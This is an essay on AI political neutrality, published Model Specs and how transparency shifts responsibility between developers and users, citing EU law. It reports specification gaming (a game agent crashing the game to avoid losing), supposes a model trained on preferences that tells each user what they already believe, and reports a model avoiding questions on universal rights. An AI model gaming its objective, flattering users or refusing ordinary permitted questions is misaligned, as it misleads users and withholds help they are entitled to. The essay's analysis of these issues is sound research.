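Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be free of slant. Moderate views are political positions too, so a model can't become neutral by moving to the centre. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral expresses a commitment to tolerance and civility. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from texts that have leanings, and so do the people who rate their answers. Models' output is partly random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

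These are good arguments against neutrality about everything at once. They are much weaker against neutrality between particular parties on a particular question. A model that tells people in every district where to register is neutral between the candidates, even though it takes for granted that voting is worthwhile. Fisher and colleagues come close to accepting this when they allow that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. They also propose eight ways to approximate neutrality:

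| Technique | How it works | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | People may not learn what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts instead of an answer | Stating the current school budget can look like approval of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label marks a slanted answer | The answer is still slanted |
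| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer | Everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's leaning | It may reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings and their likely sources | The model can still influence people who know its leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

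Most of these techniques try to avoid favouring a side in some respect, but the two kinds of transparency don't change the slant, so Ash's chatbot is no closer to neutral than Birch's. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on five qualities, and both kinds of transparency fail on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. They also define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, so it is odd to call a published slant an approximation of it.

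A better justification for system transparency is that people can't choose sensibly among models with different leanings unless they know what those leanings are. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, and their likely sources. They recommend separate labels for different countries because biases often differ between regions. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

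### Approval from every side

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes judging neutrality by survey instead of searching for a neutral point. People on each side of a dispute read an answer and say whether it fairly represents their view among others. They can approve an answer even if they dislike it or disagree with its conclusion. The best answer is the one with "maximum equal approval", where as many people as possible on each side approve and the sides approve at the same rate. Stray bases this on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors look for a text that all the major participants in a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views.

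Suppose that a survey about vouchers produced these results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for vouchers | 85% | 20% |
| Gives both cases in detail | 60% | 55% |
| Mentions both cases vaguely | 45% | 45% |

A strict reading of the requirement for equal approval rates selects the vague answer. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach together. This selects the detailed answer, because at least 55 per cent of each side approve of it. The second reading is more sensible, since the strict one rejects an answer with higher approval on both sides.

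The figures could be much lower in a bitter dispute. Stray's guess is that the best possible answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20 per cent of each side, because partisans tend to see even careful reporting as biased against them.

An answer that is neutral in this sense may still change people's minds. Stray rejects the idea of training a model to have no effect on its users' opinions, because such a model would try to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons, and might hide information or lie to do so. He therefore gives up neutrality in the sense of not steering anyone. His method also depends on values. It assumes the equal dignity of people who disagree, and somebody has to decide which groups are large enough, or affected enough, to count as sides. The method offers a way to avoid favouring any of those sides, and they can check the result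 without seeing the system prompt or the model's parameters.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, which the company publishes, as its formal framework for how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

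- *Faithfulness to human intent* means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- *Harm minimization* means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- *Honesty and transparency* mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- *Human agency* means helping people see their options, make their own decisions and carry them out.
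- *Care* means considering the situation of anyone the work affects, keeping to the norms of the society or profession concerned, and producing work that others can depend on.

The Spec also distributes authority. OpenAI sets limits, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Winner would call this arrangement political, and publishing it doesn't give users more authority.

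Anthropic guides its models with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says that this approach also makes the models' values more transparent. Fisher and colleagues say Anthropic's approach prioritises safety and avoiding harm. A model trained that way will sometimes withhold help out of caution, whether or not the person asking has read the constitution.

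A list of values also leaves hard cases open. If a man asks how to abruptly stop taking a prescribed drug, respect for his agency favours telling him, while concern about harm favours sending him to a doctor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach anyone what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Those cases may become more important. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and readers can predict less from the Spec as OpenAI relies more on that judgment.

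According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. If a government buyer accepted the Spec as a disclosure, part of what it read would describe models that OpenAI is still trying to build.

### Solutions nobody specified

Even a developer with settled intentions can't copy them into a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it scores well on some measure, and the developer hopes that the measure matches what the document describes. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well that the developer didn't want, which researchers call *specification gaming*. One system learning to play a computer game discovered bugs that let it crash the game just before it lost, which is the best move if a crashed game doesn't count as a defeat. The system that judged skin lesions partly by the rulers in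 its training photographs had also found a solution nobody intended.

Like the makers of the HP camera, the designers couldn't have disclosed a problem they hadn't thought of. Someone watching the game would notice a crash, but it is harder to notice when training settles on one of several reasonable interpretations of a vague goal, because the result looks like success.

Something similar could happen with political opinions. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. Suppose a developer publishes a commitment to honesty and trains its model on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people choose the answer that agrees with them 60 times out of 100, training will reward agreement. The model may learn to tell supporters of vouchers that vouchers work and opponents that they don't. Its answers would look balanced when averaged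 over all users, although each user would get a slanted one. Nobody would have written this preference down, and inspecting the network might not show conclusively whether it is there, since several explanations can fit the same network. A tester could find it by asking the same question first as a supporter and then as an opponent.

### How models answer

Stray reports an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had told the models to discuss politics and include their "own subjective thoughts", but had not told them to persuade anyone. Someone who read those instructions would have expected the models to give opinions, but wouldn't have known which candidate those opinions would favour. Stray points out that the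 shift doesn't prove bias, because people may have heard good arguments.

Fisher and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the results show how published values can differ from behaviour. The researchers first decided what kind of answer each question deserved: direct answers to questions about how to vote and universal human rights, refusals of harmful requests, and either several viewpoints or an openly labelled slant on political opinions.

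GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3 per cent of the political questions. Llama took a side without saying so on 8.1 per cent of them, and R1 did so on 20.8 per cent. Claude was the most cautious. Asked about universal rights, it gave several viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 per cent. Fisher and colleagues think this probably came from Anthropic's emphasis on safety, though they didn't test that explanation. If they are right, the published value shaped the model in a way that few readers would have predicted. Someone who knows that a developer puts safety first will expect caution about weapons, but probably not about whether everyone has a right to education.

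The measurements have weaknesses. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and it came closest to the researchers' standard. When two people checked a sample of 15 answers from each set of questions, the agreement rate was 75 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. The standard also reflects the researchers' values, because they decided that questions about human rights deserve a direct answer and questions about taxes deserve a balanced one.

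Fisher and colleagues call Llama and R1 open-source, but they don't meet the GSA's new definition of a fully open model. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, that definition requires the architecture, parameters, code and datasets all to be public. Meta and DeepSeek published the parameters but not the training data, which makes Llama and R1 open-weight models. Both models gave slanted answers more often than the two closed models. Fisher and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may have added extra filters around their models. If so, parts that outsiders couldn't inspect made the answers more balanced. A comparison of four models can't establish this, but it counts against the view that values enter a system only through what its makers hide.

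With a fully open model such as Apertus, researchers can use the training data and intermediate versions to look for the stage of training at which a leaning appears and the texts that may have caused it. They can then train a version that leans less, but they will have to decide which views should become more common in the new data.

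## Does transparency move responsibility to users?

Researchers who retrain Apertus to lean less will share responsibility for whatever leaning the new version has, because they chose its new training data. The transparency argument is right about people like them. People can usually be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew roughly what they were doing and had some control over it, and disclosure provides much of that knowledge. A hospital that buys a risk score without learning that it predicts spending can fairly complain that the developer didn't tell it, but it can't make that complaint once it knows.

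Müller explains this in terms of justification. When a bank turns somebody down, that person wants reasons, and a loan officer who can't find out how the score was produced can't give them. He thinks the realistic aim of explainable AI, for now, is to let the people who use a system explain the decisions they base on it. In his view, people who only receive a system's output and have no control over it aren't responsible for it.

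Ignorance excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have known better. Heyndels argues that designers who create new technology for many people have a huge responsibility to assess its possible harms, so their ignorance of a harm can itself be culpable. The same applies to users. If a developer gives a bank a clear ten-page report on whom its model wrongly rejects, and the bank files it unread, the bank can't plead ignorance. Disclosure can therefore make users responsible even for things they never learned, which is more than the transparency argument requires. But a small charity could hardly be held responsible in this way for what it missed in a two-thousand-page report.

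### Designs that keep people from correcting mistakes

Martin argues that developers are accountable for a system's ethical consequences if they design it so that the people around it can't take responsibility for a decision. Every way of making decisions produces mistakes, so somebody has to find them, judge how serious they are and correct them. In a factory, an inspector can pull out a faulty product before it ships. If an engineer builds a machine that labels each product and ships it immediately, nobody can do this, and the engineer has in effect abolished the inspector's job. Developers of algorithms similarly decide who does what.

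In one of her examples, the Red Cross refused to hire Catherine Taylor because software had matched her with another person's damaging record. The same false match came up when Taylor applied for federal housing, but an official questioned it. The official could not have questioned the match if the system had shown only the word "ineligible".

She argues that developers are accountable partly because, if they leave out the means of catching mistakes, it will be very hard for others to add it later. They also choose which institutions to join. Defendants in court are entitled to challenge the evidence against them, so a company that won't let defendants examine its risk scores shouldn't sell them to courts.

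Making a system transparent may shift some responsibility from its developer to its users. Martin thinks more of the burden falls on users when they really can find, judge and correct a system's mistakes, and that seems right for the mistakes they can correct. But even if developers are responsible for a system's mistakes when they hide how it works, it doesn't follow that they aren't responsible when they reveal it, just as blaming drivers who run red lights for their crashes doesn't clear every driver who crosses on green.

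Seeing how a system works also isn't enough to correct it. An employer can't learn from complete documentation of a hiring model how the people it rejected would have done. The developer could have built in a check, such as having the employer interview a few low-scoring applicants each month, and documentation can't replace that. Users may miss even a mistake in plain view, as people who studied the workings of an apartment-pricing model did.

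A developer that discloses its choices is still responsible for making them. Suppose a firm has two equally accurate versions of a hiring model, but one wrongly rejects twice as many disabled applicants as the other. The firm sells that version and discloses the difference on the first page of the manual. An employer who knowingly buys it is to blame, but so is the firm, because it could have sold the other version.

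### What a complete transfer would require

For responsibility to pass entirely from developer to user, at least four things would have to be true:

1. The user understands the system well enough to foresee the outcome in question.
2. The user can change the system.
3. The user can refuse it at a bearable cost.
4. Nobody else bears the effects.

Users who don't understand a system have agreed to something other than what they got. If they can't change it, they have to accept the developer's good and bad choices together. If they can't refuse it, their agreement means little. Their agreement also doesn't cover risks to other people, which is the limit people most easily forget when they compare disclosure to medical consent. A patient who signs a consent form accepts risks only to her own body.

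| | Understands it | Can change it | Can refuse it | Nobody else bears the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert using an open model at home | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A caseworker with a documented score | In part | No | Rarely | No |
| A loan applicant | Rarely | No | Only by giving up the loan | Mostly |

An expert programmer downloads an open model, retrains it on her own bank statements and uses it to manage her savings. She sets it to favour risky shares and loses €5,000. Nearly all the responsibility for the loss is hers. She may not fully understand the model, because even an expert can have every parameter of a network without knowing what its parts represent. But if she is aware of that gap, she has knowingly risked her own money, which people are entitled to do. The developers would bear more of the responsibility if they had known that the model confused two currencies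 and had not disclosed it, although the model would then not have been completely transparent. If she passes the retrained model on to her neighbours, she becomes a developer herself, with their savings at stake.

Suppose a welfare office gives a caseworker full documentation for a score like Amsterdam's and tells her to use the score. She can't change the threshold or retrain the model. She is allowed to overrule the score, but she has to close 30 files in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves 15 minutes for each. Checking a flag properly takes 45 minutes, so she could check only ten a day even if she did nothing else.

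She is still answerable for some things. If she knows that a flag rests on an out-of-date address, she should say so. Most of the remaining responsibility belongs to the developer and to the office, which chose the score, the threshold and the quota. The office is also a "user", so telling users to take responsibility leaves open whether that means the caseworker or her employer. The human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, likens the term to its own idea of "blame leakage".

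The applicant whom the bank scores comes close to meeting the last condition, since the harm falls mainly on her. That makes little difference, because she didn't choose the system and can't adjust it. She can refuse it only by going without the loan, and if most lenders buy the same score, trying another bank doesn't help. She is responsible for the accuracy of what she tells the bank, such as her income, but not for the weight the model gives to income, even if the bank has published that weight.

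### Blame and compensation

An informed user can become responsible for relying on a bad system without making the developer any less responsible for building it. Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose, and a pharmacist notices and dispenses it anyway. The pharmacist has done something seriously wrong, but the doctor's mistake is just as bad as it was before the pharmacist noticed it. Talk of *moving* responsibility suggests a fixed total, which fits compensation but need not fit blame. If a court awards €10,000 in compensation and the user pays €6,000, the developer pays the other €4,000.

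One person's conduct sometimes reduces another's responsibility by changing what the other knew or could do. If a pharmacist calls to ask about a dose and the doctor falsely reassures her, she has a decent excuse. Disclosure can help a developer in a similar way, partly by answering a charge of deception. A developer that clearly warned people not to rely on a model for drug doses also has a better defense if someone does, though how much better depends on whether it could easily have stopped the model from giving doses.

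Ordinary people partly share this view. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, earlier research found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expect developers to pay more. But some experiments suggest that people hold one party less responsible when another is involved. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human user lower ratings once the researchers added a developer to the chain of events, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. The drop in the user's ratings was statistically significant when the AI had a medium degree of agency, and smaller when it had little.

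This is some evidence against the pharmacist example as an account of how people think, although it doesn't settle who deserves blame. It also gives developers little reassurance, because participants judged the user less harshly when a developer was involved. They judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had never carried out any evaluations, so developers may not seem any more innocent for not looking for problems.

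Warnings don't reliably persuade people either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative designs in language models, some participants saw companies' notices that a model may be wrong as an attempt to deflect blame. When participants didn't notice a manipulative pattern, or thought it was normal, they more often held the model or even its users responsible. A person who is manipulated without noticing may therefore blame herself more readily than the company, but that is a poor reason to think the company isn't responsible.

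### Explanations and the people who receive them

A bank that wants to be open with a rejected applicant often gives her a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been $4,000 higher." Supporters hope these explanations will help people understand decisions, contest them and do better next time.

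Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, think explanations given after a decision can also wrongly shift blame to the system or to the applicant. People tend to blame those who act for bad reasons, so if a system appears to give its reasons, they may start to blame it and overlook its developers. An explanation addressed to the applicant suggests that she understands the system and could have influenced the result, and a common view is that whoever understands and controls a system is responsible for it. But the explanation may be useless to her. If the bank tells her that she lacked collateral, for example, she can't simply buy a house to provide it.

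As with the Florida rule list, one decision can have several true explanations, and the choice between them affects who gets the blame. If the bank mentions only her income, it seems that she was rejected because she fell short. If leaving her postcode out of the model would also have changed the result, saying so would draw attention to the developer's decision to include it. Lima and colleagues worry that firms will deliberately take advantage of this choice, and will cite their explanations as a reason they don't need regulation.

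Explanations are still worth giving despite this worry. If the applicant learns that the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she can correct it and gain some control over the next decision on her own application. But she has no say in how the model treats other applicants or whether it uses postcodes.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, later tested part of this worry in three studies with 1,153 participants. Simple explanations made no difference to how much people blamed an AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, people blamed developers and users more, but not the AI. The studies therefore gave little support to the fear that explanations turn the machine into a scapegoat. They didn't measure how much people blamed the applicant, so the more troubling half of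 the 2022 argument remains untested.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the ideal of the well-informed individual. They argue that transparency requires people to seek out information about a system, interpret it and work out why it matters. It also assumes that people can compare systems and have somewhere to discuss what they find. Most people have neither the time nor the training. Even those who have both may find that disclosure changes nothing, because some organisations don't fear exposure. Data brokers, who trade in people's personal information, have so far stayed in business despite repeated exposure. A firm can also hide important information by releasing it among a huge number of irrelevant documents.

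One reply is that individuals needn't do this work alone. Hardly anyone checks the accounts of the companies they invest in, because auditors and journalists do it for them. In Amsterdam, reporters with statistical skills tested the welfare model on behalf of people who couldn't have tested it themselves. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable unless its makers' disclosures have a critical audience. This is a good defence of disclosure, but it doesn't support the claim that disclosure makes users responsible. If it takes journalists to find what is wrong with a model, a caseworker or an applicant who missed it has a reasonable excuse.

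Ananny and Crawford still want people to look inside a system, but also across it, at the institutions and habits around the code. That would help with the caseworker, because her employer's quota of 30 files largely determines whether she can correct the model's mistakes but appears nowhere in the model's documentation.

### Secrecy as a shield

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give strong reasons why a developer who wants to treat users fairly should not tell them less. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) who can't easily check the work. Car owners have this problem with mechanics. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the public has it with the agencies and firms that make decisions about people's jobs, credit and schooling.

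Such agents can serve themselves by putting too little effort into accuracy, because outsiders don't know how much better they could have done. They can also concentrate on the errors that make headlines. A court system gets far more criticism for releasing one defendant who commits a new crime than for needlessly detaining many who wouldn't have, so whoever designs its risk score has a motive to reduce the first kind of error even if the second becomes more common. Automation leaves these motives in place and moves the discretion to an earlier stage. Amazon built a CV-screening system meant to make hiring more neutral, but trained it on records of hiring that had favoured men. The bias then came from a decision about training data instead of managers' individual hiring decisions.

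Organisations then have a motive to hide such decisions. They usually justify this by saying that people would "game" the system if they knew how it worked, or that competitors would steal it. Cofone and Strandburg think both dangers are real but much rarer than organisations suggest. Disclosure makes gaming a serious problem only if the system relies on imperfect proxies and the disclosed facts concern something people can easily change to raise their score without becoming more deserving. An applicant can't game her age or the choice of training data. If she pays off a debt because she has learned that debts count, she may really have become a safer borrower. Trade secrets are meant to let inventors recover their investment, and a firm that a government has already paid to design a system has done so.

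One proposal is to start by disclosing facts that neither help people cheat nor reveal trade secrets, such as where the data came from, what the system aims at and how often it is wrong about each group. If the errors fell much more heavily on one group or in one direction, the organisation would have to disclose more unless it could give a good explanation. Sensitive details could go to auditors, an expert agency or a court instead of the public. A problem acknowledged in the proposal is that auditors have their own interests, especially when the firm they audit pays them. A bank may also object that it works for its shareholders, not the public. The proposal's answer is that laws against discrimination already give the bank duties to the public, though how far those duties extend is controversial. The proposal would still work if those duties were narrow, because a regulator who enforces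 only the law against discrimination needs the error rates.

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows one way to handle the conflict between explaining a decision and protecting trade secrets. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the credit company believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the customer's interests against the company's.

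By Martin's argument, a developer who hides a system's flaws takes on more responsibility, because it has prevented everybody else from correcting them. In practice, that developer is also the least likely to be held accountable, since the people it has harmed can't show what went wrong. Disclosure helps them show it, which is a much better reason to demand it than the hope that it will shift responsibility to users.

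### Obvious dangers and warnings in law

American courts once accepted a rule close to step 3 of the transparency argument. In 1950 New York's highest court decided that manufacturers had no duty to protect people against a danger that anyone could see. A farm worker had caught his hands in the exposed rollers of a machine for topping onions, and he lost his case because nothing about the rollers was hidden.

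The same court abandoned the rule in 1976. A printing-press operator had reached towards a moving cylinder to remove a speck from the plate, and the press had crushed his hand. He knew the danger, but stopping the machine would have meant losing hours of printing. The court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design such dangers out of its product. A jury could still consider how obvious the danger was when deciding whether the operator had been careless, but an obvious danger no longer ruled out the claim. Most other states have taken the same view. The old rule was odd because it encouraged manufacturers to leave a blade in plain sight rather than risk concealing it badly. A lending model with a published flaw is like the press without a guard, except that the person it injures is usually not the operator.

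The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software such as AI systems, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The Directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to injured people by contract. According to its preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Executive Order 14319, by contrast, lets a company satisfy the order's neutrality principle largely through disclosure.

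Its rules on shared fault fit the example of the doctor and the pharmacist. If a clinic carelessly relies on a defective diagnostic system, the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the clinic. A court can reduce the payment if the patient was also at fault. Secrecy can also be expensive for the manufacturer, because a court can order it to produce evidence when a claim is plausible, and presumes that the product was defective if it refuses.

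But the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Financial loss and discrimination don't count on their own, so the loan applicant can't use it. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. This protects a volunteer whose code the programmer used to manage her savings. It would also protect the volunteer if the code harmed a stranger, so the exemption doesn't closely match the four conditions. A company that builds the code into a commercial product is liable for the result.

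The EU's AI Act does more for the applicant. It divides duties between *providers*, who are roughly the developers, and *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. For these uses, providers must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also build the system so that a human overseer can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, which is close to what Martin asks for.

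Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. An office that allowed its caseworker 15 minutes per file would struggle to show that it had met the oversight duty. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and someone seriously harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

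These duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models for the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models.

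The Act does transfer a provider's duties when a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system. The deployer becomes the provider of the modified version, and the original provider stops being one for that version, though it normally still has to supply the information the new provider needs. Publishing a model's documentation doesn't trigger this transfer. A bank that reads all the documentation and uses the model unchanged remains a deployer, and the developer keeps its own duties.
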